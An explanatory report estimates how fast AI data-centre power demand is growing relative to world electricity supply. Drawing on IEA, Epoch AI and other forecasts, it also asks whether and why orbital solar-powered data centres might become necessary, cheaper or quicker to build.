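# Can electricity on Earth keep up with AI computing, and when would solar power in orbit be needed?

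## What the question asks and how it is measured

Artificial intelligence runs in data centres, buildings full of specialised chips that draw electricity day and night. The computing capacity of those chips is growing far faster than the supply of electricity. Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in the industry, found in October 2026 that the capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026), a forecast by the intergovernmental International Energy Agency, puts the rise in world demand at 3% in 2025 and 3.6% in 2026. At 3.6% a year, demand takes almost twenty years to double. Computing that kept doubling every nine months would double about 26 times in that period, to tens of millions of times its present size. Well before then, growth in computing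 will have to slow, or each unit of computing will have to use far less electricity, or the electricity will have to come from somewhere new.

Several companies propose to run AI chips on solar power in orbit. On 25 November 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission approved SpaceX's request to launch one million orbital data centres, as Neenan (2026) reported in *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers*. Google put a test satellite with four AI chips into orbit in October 2026, and Jeff Bezos's rocket company Blue Origin has filed plans for 51,600 satellites, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *As companies pour billions into Earth-based AI infrastructure*. The start-up Starcloud has flown a single Nvidia H100 chip and plans a five-gigawatt station. All of them would put the chips in orbit and send only data down, whereas older schemes for space-based solar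 power would have beamed the energy to the ground. Google's engineers, Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, chose to move the computing because getting the power back to Earth had been a major difficulty for the older schemes.

### Power, energy and capacity

Power is the rate at which energy is used. A data centre that draws one gigawatt (GW), or a billion watts, uses one gigawatt-hour of energy every hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so a steady draw of 1 GW uses 8,760 gigawatt-hours, or 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh), a year. Dividing a year's consumption in terawatt-hours by 8.76 therefore gives the average power in gigawatts.

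The IEA estimates that all data centres together used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025. Most of them do ordinary computing as well as AI. Since 1 GW running all year uses 8.76 TWh, this is an average of about 55 GW. The world consumed 28,600 TWh, an average of roughly 3,265 GW, or 3.3 terawatts (TW), so data centres used about 1.7% of the total.

It is worth converting any large power figure into annual energy use when the source does not. The University of Virginia's *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026) states that the United States will need "terawatts of power" to keep its lead in AI. A single terawatt, drawn all year, is 8,760 TWh, which is eighteen times what the world's data centres used in 2025 and close to a third of all electricity used worldwide. The United States could still need that much at some date, but the world would be very different from today's. The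 business news site Quartz erred in the other direction, describing a terawatt-hour as roughly what the United Kingdom uses in a month. The UK uses about 300 TWh a year, so a terawatt-hour lasts it little more than a day.

Gigawatts can measure either average power or power capacity. The 55 GW above is average power, calculated from a year of consumption. Capacity is the most power a site can draw at one moment, and builders announce data centres by their capacity. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW. The estimate multiplies each chip's maximum rated power by the number sold, then by 2.5 to allow for servers, networking, cooling and the rest of the building. Dividing this 30 GW by the 55 GW would overstate AI's share of data-centre electricity, because the 30 GW assumes that every chip runs at maximum power at the same moment, which does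 not happen in practice. The IEA adds that developers often ask for a larger grid connection than they need at first and fill the building with servers over time, which widens the gap between the announced capacity and the power actually used.

Even careful writers mix capacity with average consumption. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) projects that American AI data centres could demand 100 GW by the end of the decade if trends continue, and compares this with the 120 GW that American industry consumed on average in 2025. The 100 GW is probably capacity, so the data centres' average consumption would be lower, and further below industry's than the comparison suggests.

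Power plants have the same gap between maximum and average. Engineers express it as the capacity factor, which is the energy a plant produces in a year divided by what it would produce at full capacity for all 8,760 hours. This gap is why a 1 GW solar farm cannot run a 1 GW data centre. Suppose the farm has a capacity factor of 25% and the data centre draws 80% of its capacity on average. Both figures are illustrative, and the farm's true capacity factor depends on latitude, cloud and whether the panels turn to follow the sun. The farm then produces 2.19 TWh a year, an average of 250 megawatts (MW, thousandths of a gigawatt), while the data centre needs 7.0 TWh a year, an average of 800 MW. Producing as much energy as the data centre uses in a year would take 3.2 GW of panels.

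Even then, supply doesn't match demand at night, when the panels produce nothing and the chips keep running. *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), a cost study by the research group Forethought, notes that a solar site also needs large batteries and backup generators to power a data centre around the clock. Gas plants can run at night, but according to the IEA, a data centre that relies on its own gas plants still has to build 30% to 70% more generating capacity than its demand to cover breakdowns and swings in load.

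The case for orbit also starts with the capacity factor. A satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit follows the line between day and night around the Earth, so its panels face the sun almost constantly and their capacity factor is close to 100%. Forethought estimates that a panel there produces three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on the ground. In the Google paper, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues give a figure of up to eight times, but they compare with a panel at mid-latitude, where the sun is weaker than in a desert, which probably explains much of the difference.

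### Doubling time

A quantity that grows at a constant percentage rate always takes the same time to double, whatever its size. If it starts at N₀ and grows at a continuous rate r, then after t years it has reached N₀ × e^(rt). It has doubled when e^(rt) equals 2, which gives the doubling time:

T = ln 2 ÷ r ≈ 0.693 ÷ r

Statistics usually report growth over a whole year, and the continuous rate r is the natural logarithm of the yearly multiple. For electricity growing at 3.6% a year, r is ln 1.036, or 0.0354, and the doubling time T is 19.6 years. For chip sales growing 2.5-fold a year, r is ln 2.5, or 0.916, and T is 0.76 years, which is Epoch AI's nine months. Taking the logarithm makes little difference for small percentages but a large difference for big ones. Growth of 2.5-fold is an increase of 150%, and dividing 0.693 by 1.5 instead of 0.916 would give a doubling time of five and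 a half months instead of nine.

| What is growing | Growth in one year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| World electricity consumption, 2025 (IEA) | 3% | 23 years |
| Electricity use of all data centres, 2025 (IEA) | 17% | 4.4 years |
| Electricity use of AI-focused data centres, 2025 (IEA) | 50% | 1.7 years |
| Power requirements of AI data centres (Ostrovsky) | about 100% | 1 year |
| Computing capacity of AI chips sold per quarter (Epoch AI) | about 150% | 9 months |

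"AI is growing exponentially" can thus mean a doubling time of nine months or of nearly two years, or of more than four years if the speaker means data centres in general. Computing capacity doubles fastest partly because each new generation of chips does more work per watt. The rows that count power or consumption are the relevant ones for electricity. Some figures describe annual additions and others the installed stock. The last row counts only new chips, and the total in service can grow faster or slower than sales until sales have grown at a steady rate for some years.

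If demand for electricity keeps doubling, finding more supply may only delay a shortage. A tenfold increase takes ln 10 ÷ ln 2, or 3.3, doublings, so if demand doubles every year, a tenfold larger supply delays the shortage by three years and four months. The delay is under six years at the 50% growth rate of AI-focused data centres, and nearly fifteen years at the 17% rate of data centres as a whole. Estimates of how much electricity the Earth could supply may therefore differ by a factor of ten but put the shortage only a few years apart, while a modest difference in the assumed growth rate can move the date by decades.

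The same holds for supplies beyond the Earth. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, who argue for computing in space, note that the Sun emits more than 100 trillion times humanity's total electricity production, which is about 47 doublings. The eightfold advantage of an orbital panel provides three doublings. The orbit they have in mind is also limited. They write of the "terawatts of compute capacity" that could fit into it, which is the same order of magnitude as the world's present electricity consumption. No supply, in orbit or on the ground, can sustain yearly doubling for long, so the useful question is how far growth goes before it slows.

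### Three meanings of "necessary"

Whether AI will need solar power in orbit depends on what "need" means. It may mean that Earth physically cannot supply the power, that orbit is cheaper, or that a data centre in orbit is quicker to build or to get permission for. In the last two cases, Earth could still supply the power. People who argue for orbital data centres often switch between these claims without saying so. For instance, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) describes SpaceX's plan as a way to sidestep the "physical and regulatory limitations" of sites on the ground, but physical and regulatory limits require different evidence.

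Showing a physical limit would require measuring the energy available on Earth (sunlight on usable land, wind, nuclear and fossil fuel) and the heat the planet can shed, then showing that demand will keep growing until it reaches them. A five-year wait for a grid connection is not evidence of such a limit, and a forecast for 2030 is evidence only if the amount forecast is large compared with what the Earth could produce. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues expect AI to draw more directly on the Sun's output "at some point in the future" but do not name a year. Forethought doubts that power is a fundamental constraint, because turbine makers can expand and data centres can run off-grid on a mixture of gas, solar panels and batteries, though at a higher cost.

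In January 2026, Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said that within two or three years the "lowest-cost place to put AI will be space". This is a claim about cost, so it could be true even if Earth had electricity to spare. It depends on the launch price per kilogram, the mass of panels and radiators needed for each kilowatt of computing, the number of chips that fail in orbit, where no technician can replace them, and the cost of round-the-clock power on the ground. *What if AI data centres were put in space?* (Vale, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, describes the main barrier as economic rather than technical and future launch costs as a key factor. The comparison also depends on the source of power on the ground, because electricity from an existing grid and electricity from a purpose-built solar farm with batteries have very different prices.

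Speed depends on waiting times on the ground and building rates in space. The IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* reports more than 2,500 GW of projects stalled in grid connection queues worldwide, including power plants, storage and large users such as data centres. According to Scientific American's *Data Centers in Space Aren’t as Wild as They Sound*, some technology executives describe orbit as a way to escape fights over permits. SpaceX got its permit quickly, less than a year after it applied. Neenan reports that the licence requires one satellite in orbit by November 2033, half of the million by November 2038 and the rest by November 2040. SpaceX may well move faster than these deadlines. On the ground, Ostrovsky cites the example of Musk's AI company xAI, which used gas turbines to bring a 140 MW data centre into service in 122 days. The fair comparison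 is the time from decision to working chips, at the same scale, on the ground and in orbit.

An operator might accept a higher price to save time. Chips cost far more than the electricity they use, as Ostrovsky notes, and they earn nothing without power. Orbit could therefore appeal to operators because it is faster, even while it costs more, but it could lose that advantage if grid queues shorten.

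Quartz argues that the whole case for orbit fails unless AI needs so much computing, for so long, that the conventional grid cannot keep up. That is right if the case rests on a physical limit and largely right if it rests on speed, but not if it rests on cost. If launch became cheap enough for an orbital data centre to undercut one on the ground, companies would have a reason to build in orbit even if electricity demand had stopped growing.

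## How growth in computing becomes growth in power demand

Three quantities determine how much power capacity AI needs: the computing capacity of its chips, the computing that each watt delivers, and the power that the rest of the site draws. One equation links them:

power capacity = (computing capacity ÷ computing per watt) × site overhead

Computing capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents, where one H100-equivalent is the peak speed of one Nvidia H100 chip. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the database behind most of the growth rates below, speed means the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second. A Google TPU v7 can perform 2.3 times as many as an H100, so it counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents. Computing per watt is this speed divided by the chip's rated power, roughly the most it can draw for a sustained period. Site overhead is the power capacity of the whole site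 divided by the rated power of its AI chips.

Nvidia's H100 chip has a rated power of 700 watts. A million of them need 0.7 GW, and the whole site needs 1.75 GW if it uses 2.5 times as much power as the chips alone. The later B200 has a rated power of 1,200 watts but provides about as much computing as 2.5 H100s, so a B200 site with the same computing capacity and the same overhead needs about 1.2 GW.

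As long as the overhead stays constant, power grows by the yearly multiple for computing divided by the yearly multiple for computing per watt. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) attributes the nine-month doubling in the performance of leading AI supercomputers to 1.6 times as many chips each year and 1.6 times the performance per chip. Each chip also draws more power than its predecessors did, so power grows faster than the number of chips, though more slowly than computing capacity. Nvidia's B300, which went on sale in 2025, is rated at 1,400 watts, twice as much as the H100.

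### How fast computing capacity is growing

In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that quarterly sales of AI computing capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. Epoch labels this rate as growth in total capacity, but both it and the October estimate of 2.5-fold a year since 2024 are for quarterly sales. Epoch estimates each maker's sales from revenue, prices and company statements, then converts them to H100-equivalents. It fitted an exponential trend to the results to get the January figure, which has a 90% confidence interval of 2.7-fold to 4.1-fold.

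The two rates differ mainly because the January fit includes 2023. Epoch AI estimates that sales grew about sixfold that year, as H100 purchases surged after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

Power demand depends on all the chips in service. After a surge in sales, this stock grows faster than sales for a few years because new sales are large compared with everything installed before. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the stock tripled in 2025 while new installations grew 2.7-fold. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock will eventually grow at that rate too, and 60% of the computing capacity in service at any time will be less than a year old.

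If chip sales then held steady and few old chips retired, this young stock would still grow by 60% in the following year and by 38% in the year after that. Power demand could therefore keep rising for years after chip sales levelled off.

It is less clear whether growth has slowed further since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of a slowdown in quarterly sales, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. Nvidia had begun shipping its next generation, Rubin, but had booked no revenue from it by the quarter that ended in July 2026. Later figures don't point to a slowdown. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for November 2026 put one-year growth in computing capacity at 2.6-fold. Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026 to 2 million H100-equivalents. In the third quarter of 2025, the five largest chip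 designers together sold about 3.9 million H100-equivalents.

A rate near 2.5-fold a year also fits the longer record. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of all installed Nvidia chips has grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019, which makes 2023 look like the exception. Spending trends imply a similar rate of about 2.2-fold a year, since the hyperscalers' capital expenditure has been growing by about 70% a year and chips have become about 30% more cost-effective a year (1.7 × 1.3 ≈ 2.2).

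### What efficiency takes off

Computing per watt has improved by 40% a year for leading AI chips and by 26% a year for a broader set of graphics chips used in machine learning, according to Epoch AI, which studied the question with EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry. Dividing the growth in computing by the growth in efficiency gives the growth in power:

| Growth in computing per year | Growth in computing per watt per year | Growth in power per year | Doubling time of power |
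|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 40% | 1.8-fold | 14 months |
| 2.5-fold | 26% | 2.0-fold | 12 months |
| 2.5-fold | none | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| 3.3-fold | 40% | 2.4-fold | 10 months |
| 3.3-fold | 26% | 2.6-fold | 9 months |

Epoch's January table of chip sales gives a more direct estimate because it lists the rated power of nearly every model. The combined rated power of chips sold rose from 0.73 GW in the first quarter of 2024 to 2.1 GW in the third quarter of 2025, so the power of new chips was doubling every year. Their computing capacity grew 2.7-fold a year over the same period, which implies that efficiency improved by about a third each year. This comparison uses only two quarters and omits an early Amazon chip that has no power rating in the table, but it suggests that 1.8-fold is a little low for recent years. With an overhead of 2.5, the chips sold in the third quarter of 2025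 needed 5.3 GW of site capacity.

The 40% may also be too high for the newest hardware. A B200 needs about 475 watts per H100-equivalent, compared with 700 for the H100, and it reached the market a little over two years later, so efficiency improved by about 19% a year. The B300 is less efficient than the B200 on this measure because its rated power is higher and its 8-bit speed is about the same. Two or three chips are too few to disprove a trend fitted to many, but if gains stay closer to 20% than 40%, power will double about every eleven months instead of every fourteen.

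For a single training run, the equation must also include duration, because a developer can draw less power by spreading the same calculation over more days. The computing used to train the largest models has grown four- to fivefold a year, but the power drawn has grown only 2.2-fold a year. Part of the difference comes from better chips, and most of the rest comes from longer runs, whose duration has grown 26% to 50% a year. Many runs now last more than 100 days, which is longer than developers want to wait for results. Epoch therefore expects durations to grow more slowly and the power drawn by the largest runs to grow 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year.

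The site overhead has little effect on growth rates but a large effect on totals. AI chips use about 40% of a site's power, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, so the overhead is 1/0.4, or 2.5. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) assumes that cooling and other building equipment add 20% to the power of the computing equipment at sites built by hyperscalers such as Google and Amazon, and 40% elsewhere, unless there is better evidence about a particular site. The remaining factor of about two comes from other equipment in the server halls, such as ordinary processors, networking and power conversion.

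Operators can cut this overhead, but the possible saving is limited. If cooling and building equipment adds 30% to the power a site's computers use, eliminating that overhead entirely would cut the site's power by 23%. With power growing 1.8-fold a year, growth would cancel the saving in about five months.

### How much capacity is in service

Epoch AI's estimate of 30 GW for the end of 2025 is about the same as New York State's peak demand and 1.5 times that of the Netherlands. It covers about 20 million H100-equivalents, or 1.5 kW of site capacity for each. The estimate assumes that site power is 2.5 times chip power. *AI Chip Sales* describes the ratio as roughly 2, which would lower the estimate to 24 GW.

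Some of those chips were not yet running, because cloud companies take weeks or months to install new hardware. Epoch AI estimates that 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were in operation, which would need roughly 18 to 24 GW. Their average power use is lower, typically 60% to 80% of capacity at the large sites that Epoch AI tracks. On these figures, AI drew an average of 11 to 19 GW at the end of 2025, or a fifth to a third of the 55 GW that all data centres averaged over the year.

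Ostrovsky gives only "tens of gigawatts" for mid-2026, but Epoch's survey of large sites allows a rough estimate for later in the year. In late November it covered 99 AI data centres with a combined capacity of 20.4 GW. In September, when the survey covered 86 sites, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put their share of the world's AI computing at 44%. If the 99 sites have a similar share and need as much power per unit of computing as the rest, the world total is about 46 GW. The extra sites have probably raised the share, which would lower the total, but sites outside the survey may have older, less efficient chips, which would raise the total. Demand growing 1.8-fold a year from 30 GW would have reached about 51 GW by the same date. The two figures are reasonably close, but the survey estimate is too crude to confirm the growth rate.

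The largest single sites have been growing faster than this. Since mid-2024, the record for power used by one site's computing equipment, excluding cooling, has doubled every ten months, or grown 2.3-fold a year. The record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year, Epoch AI found. Together, these rates imply that computing per watt improved by about 43% a year, very close to the trend for leading chips. They agree partly because Epoch often calculates a site's power from the number and type of its chips. For the whole industry, dividing 3.3-fold annual growth in computing by a 1.4-fold gain in efficiency also gives a ten-month doubling in power. But the site records are a poor guide to the industry total, because they rise faster than the total whenever companies concentrate their chips on bigger campuses.

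In late November 2026, the largest AI data center by power was Colossus 2 in Memphis, run by SpaceX's AI business, with 1,246 MW of computing equipment. How much computing a site gets from its power depends heavily on its chips. Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, the second largest, had 1,037 MW. That was 26% more than the third largest, the Stargate site that Oracle runs for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, but New Carlisle had 20% less computing capacity. It uses Amazon's own Trainium2 chips, which need about 740 watts per H100-equivalent, over 50% more than a B200.

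OpenAI is the only leading developer to have published its power capacity over several years. It had 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold over those two years, while its power capacity grew nine- to tenfold. Even with better chips, OpenAI's need for power tripled each year, growing much faster than in the industry as a whole.

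Electricity consumption has risen more slowly than capacity. AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025, while IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that the capacity of new "AI factories" tracked by satellite more than tripled in 18 months, or slightly more than doubled each year. Part of the gap probably comes from older AI sites, which use power but are expanding more slowly. Another part likely arises because operators fill new buildings with servers gradually, in which case some of the gap should close as those buildings fill.

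### Why efficiency has not cut demand

Better software also saves energy by reducing the number of calculations a task needs. The IEA estimates that better software and chips together have cut the energy per AI task at least tenfold each year in recent years. Ostrovsky estimates that a 100-word question to a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. The IEA calculates that if AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of the electricity data centres consume.

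Ordinary chatbot conversations can't explain the growth in demand. IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) estimates that the electricity data centres use today could generate more text than all the world's adults could read in a year. The growth comes from other uses. Generating video, reasoning at length and working as an agent (carrying out a many-step task for the user) can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as generating simple text.

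The Our World in Data article *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use* cites IEA estimates of 1.1 watt-hours for a standard request to an agent and about 50 watt-hours for one that involves reasoning. These estimates count only the electricity used by the graphics chips. An agent uses more energy because one instruction sets off many operations, which Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026* describes as repeated calls to the model, calls to other tools, searches for information and checks on the results. A user who moves from a simple question to a task that takes a thousand times as much energy cancels three years of tenfold annual savings. The number of users has also risen, with ChatGPT growing from 50 million a week in 2023 to about a billion in June 2026.

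Economists call this a rebound effect. When a service becomes cheaper, people use more of it, sometimes so much more that total consumption rises. Rental prices for chips suggest this has happened with AI. Between late 2025 and late 2026, the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing was handling considerably more agent work. Epoch reported in May 2026 that the price of an hour on an AI chip had risen by about 30% during the year. If demand had been fixed, chips would have stood idle and the price would have fallen.

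The power capacity needed depends on how many chips companies buy and how much power each one draws. Energy per task is not part of that calculation; it determines how many tasks the installed chips can perform. Better software reduces power demand only if companies buy fewer chips as a result, and so far they have bought more.

More efficient chips haven't reduced the power demand added by each dollar spent on them either. At the prices in Epoch's sales table, $1,000 spent on Nvidia's A100 chips in 2022 added 33 watts of rated power. The same amount spent on B300s in 2025 also added 33 watts, though it bought more than twice as much computing. The figures for the H100 and B200 are between 28 and 32 watts. Power demand from Nvidia's chips has therefore tended to follow spending on them. Hyperscalers have increased their capital expenditure 1.7-fold a year, close to the 1.8-fold growth in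 power that the equation gives. Forecasts of AI's electricity use depend largely on how much investment they assume.

### How long efficiency can keep improving

Epoch AI expects energy efficiency to stay on its present trend to 2030. It says this trend broadly matches Koomey's law, the observation that computing per unit of energy has doubled at fairly regular intervals for decades. Efficiency doubles about every two years if it grows 40% a year, and about every three years if it grows 26%.

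Thermodynamics limits how efficient conventional computers can become. In 1961 Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An H100 performs roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second at 700 watts, or 3.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, which is about 120 million times the minimum for a single bit. But each operation erases many bits. If it erases a thousand, which is only an order-of-magnitude guess, efficiency could improve about 120,000-fold before reaching the limit. At 40% a year, that would take 35 years.

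Engineering limits will probably come sooner. A transistor needs enough voltage for its signal to stand out from thermal noise. Chips also use much of their energy to move data along wires, which improve less than transistors do when made smaller. Some recent gains come from using fewer bits for each number, which can't continue indefinitely. Halving the bits usually lets a chip perform about twice as many operations per second, so developers have moved from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic and are now adopting 4-bit. Going from 8 bits to a single bit takes only three halvings, which limits the remaining gain from 8-bit arithmetic to about eightfold, and models may well lose too much accuracy before then.

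If efficiency stopped improving while computing kept growing 2.5-fold a year, power demand would double every nine months instead of every fourteen. Continued efficiency gains would slow the growth in demand but not stop it. At 40% a year, chips would take nearly fourteen years to become a hundred times as efficient as today's, while computing capacity would grow a hundredfold in five years at its present rate.

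## Projections of data-centre electricity use to 2030

The IEA's central projection is that the world's data centres will use 950 TWh of electricity in 2030, about double the 485 TWh of 2025 and about 3% of world demand. If AI's power capacity instead kept doubling every fourteen months, AI alone would use roughly 1,400 to 2,500 TWh that year. Part of the gap arises because the two figures count different things, and the rest because the IEA expects shortages of memory chips, electrical equipment and money to slow the industry down soon.

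### The IEA's projections

The IEA calculates future electricity use from the computer industry's five-year projections of server shipments, since servers use most of a data centre's electricity. The most important input is the number of AI chips, which the IEA calls accelerators. In April 2026 the IEA projected that yearly accelerator shipments would grow 2.2-fold between 2025 and 2030, when manufacturers would be adding about 20 GW of AI servers a year, not counting cooling.

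On these assumptions, AI-focused data centres use about 465 TWh in 2030, a little over three times as much as in 2025, which implies around 150 TWh in 2025. According to *Powering the Digital Economy* (Kauf, 2026), a presentation of the IEA's results, electricity use by conventional data centres grows by 40%. They would therefore still use half of all data-centre electricity in 2030.

The projected doubling in five years would be slower growth than in 2025. Electricity use by all data centres would grow by 14% a year, compared with 17% in 2025, while use by AI-focused sites would grow by 25% a year, half their 2025 rate.

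The IEA's newer *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, projects that data centres could use roughly 1,000 TWh by 2030 in its Stated Policies Scenario (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026). This scenario includes policies that governments have firmly developed, even if they are not yet in force. The figure is only 5% above the earlier 950 TWh, so the IEA may have raised its forecast or merely rounded it. The *Outlook*'s main scenarios changed little from the year before, despite the energy shock caused by the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz (Evans, *IEA*, 2026). The IEA also expects carbon dioxide emissions from data centres to rise by 70% by 2030 (Kitson, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, 2026). That is less than the expected rise in consumption, which implies cleaner electricity.

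The IEA first set out its range of outcomes in April 2025, in IEA's *Energy demand from AI*. The Base Case had data centres using 945 TWh in 2030, almost the same as the 2026 figure. Three other cases varied the demand for AI, the pace of efficiency gains and the severity of bottlenecks:

| Case (April 2025) | Main assumption | Data-centre use in 2035 | Share of world electricity in 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
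| Lift-Off | Faster adoption of AI, fewer supply problems | over 1,700 TWh | 4.4% |
| Base | Industry projections of server shipments, adjusted for constraints | about 1,200 TWh | about 3% |
| High Efficiency | Same demand for services, better software and hardware | about 970 TWh | 2.6% |
| Headwinds | Slower adoption, local bottlenecks, tight supply chains | about 700 TWh | under 2% |

The Base Case row is calculated from the IEA's statement that Lift-Off is about 45% higher. In Lift-Off, consumption has already tripled by 2030, to about 1,250 TWh. A year later, the IEA kept the four cases but moved Lift-Off closer to the Base Case for the years before 2030, because it thought bottlenecks had made very fast growth less likely. It also thought demand after 2030 could be higher than it had expected.

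Even in the Base Case, data centres account for less than a tenth of the growth in world electricity demand to 2030. Industry, electric vehicles and air conditioning add more. But nearly 80% of the growth in data-centre demand is in the United States and China.

### Forecasts for the United States

In the IEA's 2025 projection, American data centres use 240 TWh more in 2030 than in 2024, an increase of 130%. That implies a rise from about 185 TWh to 425 TWh, or 15% a year.

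Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated for the US Department of Energy in late 2024 that data centres could use 6.7% to 12% of the country's electricity by 2028. Particle News' *Goldman sees AI data center boom hitting a power bottleneck* attributes the range to the department. If the United States uses about 4,500 TWh in 2028, data centres would use 300 to 540 TWh of it. With steady growth on the IEA's path, they would use about 320 TWh that year, near the bottom of the laboratory's range.

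EPRI and Epoch AI projected in 2025 that AI's power capacity in the United States would grow from about 5 GW to more than 50 GW by 2030. That is a doubling about every eighteen months. The projection covers only AI, and it is for capacity rather than consumption.

Goldman Sachs has the most aggressive recent forecast. In a note of 24 November 2026, its analysts wrote that another 52 GW of data-centre capacity could come online in the United States in 2028 alone (Business Standard, *US data centre boom through 2028 will lift power, gas demand*, 2026). They expect 18 GW in 2026, according to a Chinese news report on the same research (CFi.CN, *高盛预测2028数据中心电力需求激增近三倍*, 2026). The average project is also growing, from 16 MW in 2020 to 49 MW in 2028.

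Developers had not begun building about half of the capacity planned for 2028. The IEA estimates that a data centre takes two to three years to bring into operation, so these projects have almost no time to spare. If all of them slipped to 2029 or later, developers would still add 26 GW in 2028, over 40% more than in 2026. Goldman's analysts warn that local opposition and new policies after the midterm elections could delay or cancel projects.

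### Why the forecasts differ

EPRI and Epoch AI's projection is fairly close to the IEA's when compared on the same measure. The two seem to conflict because a steady draw of 50 GW by American AI would come to 438 TWh a year, more than the IEA expects all American data centres to use, including those that don't run AI.

EPRI and Epoch AI forecast 45 GW of growth in capacity. At the 60% to 80% utilisation typical of large AI sites, that capacity would draw 27 to 36 GW on average. If 20% to 40% of the chips are still waiting to be installed, as they were at the end of 2025, the average falls to between 16 and 29 GW.

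The 240 TWh of growth that the IEA projects for the United States is equivalent to an average load of 27 GW, but it includes conventional computing as well as AI. Worldwide, the IEA attributes almost half of the growth in consumption to AI servers, about a fifth to conventional servers, and the rest to cooling and other shared equipment. Dividing the shared part in the same proportion gives AI about 70% of the growth. If that also holds in the United States, AI's share there is about 170 TWh, or 19 GW.

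The comparison is therefore between 16 to 29 GW and 19 GW, which are consistent. This assumes that the 50 GW includes chips that are not yet running. If it doesn't, EPRI and Epoch AI's projection is 1.4 to 1.9 times the IEA's, still a much smaller gap than the original figures suggest.

Forecasts based on announced projects have a different weakness, which is that many of the projects will never be built. In December 2024, large users in Texas were asking to connect 63 GW to the state's main grid, and about three-quarters of them were data centres. The total rose to 130 GW by April 2025 and over 230 GW by January 2026. The highest demand ever recorded on that grid is 85 GW. In Britain, 140 proposed data centres would together need 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's peak demand, according to IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*.

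The IEA concludes that project pipelines are not a reliable guide to demand. A developer can apply for grid connections in several places when it means to build only one data centre, and an application costs little compared with the value of an early place in the queue. Chip and server shipments are harder to inflate because each unit is counted once. But manufacturers' plans extend only a few years ahead, so forecasts based on them tend to miss any expansion that the manufacturers have not yet planned.

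### The gap between trend and forecast

The same conversions do not close the gap between the IEA's projection and the present trend. If AI's site capacity kept doubling every fourteen months, it would grow from 30 GW at the end of 2025 to about 585 GW at the end of 2030, which is 4.3 doublings in five years. The IEA projects 465 TWh for AI-focused sites, an average of 53 GW, or about one-eleventh of that capacity.

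Part of the difference again comes from comparing capacity with average power. AI's average draw at the end of 2025 was 11 to 19 GW. If that draw also doubled every fourteen months, it would reach 210 to 370 GW by the end of 2030. The IEA's figure covers the whole of 2030, and a draw growing this fast averages three-quarters of its year-end value over the year. The comparable range is therefore 160 to 280 GW, or three to five times the IEA's figure.

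The two sides agree about the present. The IEA's estimate of around 150 TWh for AI-focused sites in 2025 is an average of 17 GW, inside the range of 11 to 19 GW derived from chip sales. What separates them is the growth rate:

| Assumption about AI | Growth in one year | Average power in 2030 | Electricity use in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA Base Case, AI-focused sites | 25% | 53 GW | 465 TWh |
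| AI-focused sites keep growing as in 2025 | 50% | 130 GW | about 1,140 TWh |
| Power keeps doubling every 14 months | 81% | 160–280 GW | 1,400–2,500 TWh |

The middle row assumes that consumption keeps growing at the rate the IEA estimated for 2025. Adding conventional data centres brings the total to about 1,600 TWh, well above even the IEA's Lift-Off case. None of the IEA's cases therefore assumes that AI's electricity use will keep growing at its recent rate.

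World electricity consumption will be about 34,000 TWh in 2030 if it grows 3.6% a year. AI would use about 1.4% of that in the Base Case, and between 4% and 7% if its power demand kept doubling every fourteen months. Neither outcome comes near a physical limit on total electricity supply by 2030, though the higher one would put far more strain on the places where data centres cluster.

The most immediate reason the IEA gives for expecting a slowdown is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip. Leading AI systems had less than 150 gigabytes of it in 2023 and will have more than 1,000 by 2027. Each gigabyte takes three times as much silicon wafer to make as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, while stocks fell from almost four months' supply to about three weeks'. Bringing a new chip factory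 into operation takes about two years, so the shortage could last until at least late 2027. Analysts cited by the IEA estimate that until then, memory makers can supply enough memory for at most about 25 GW of AI servers a year.

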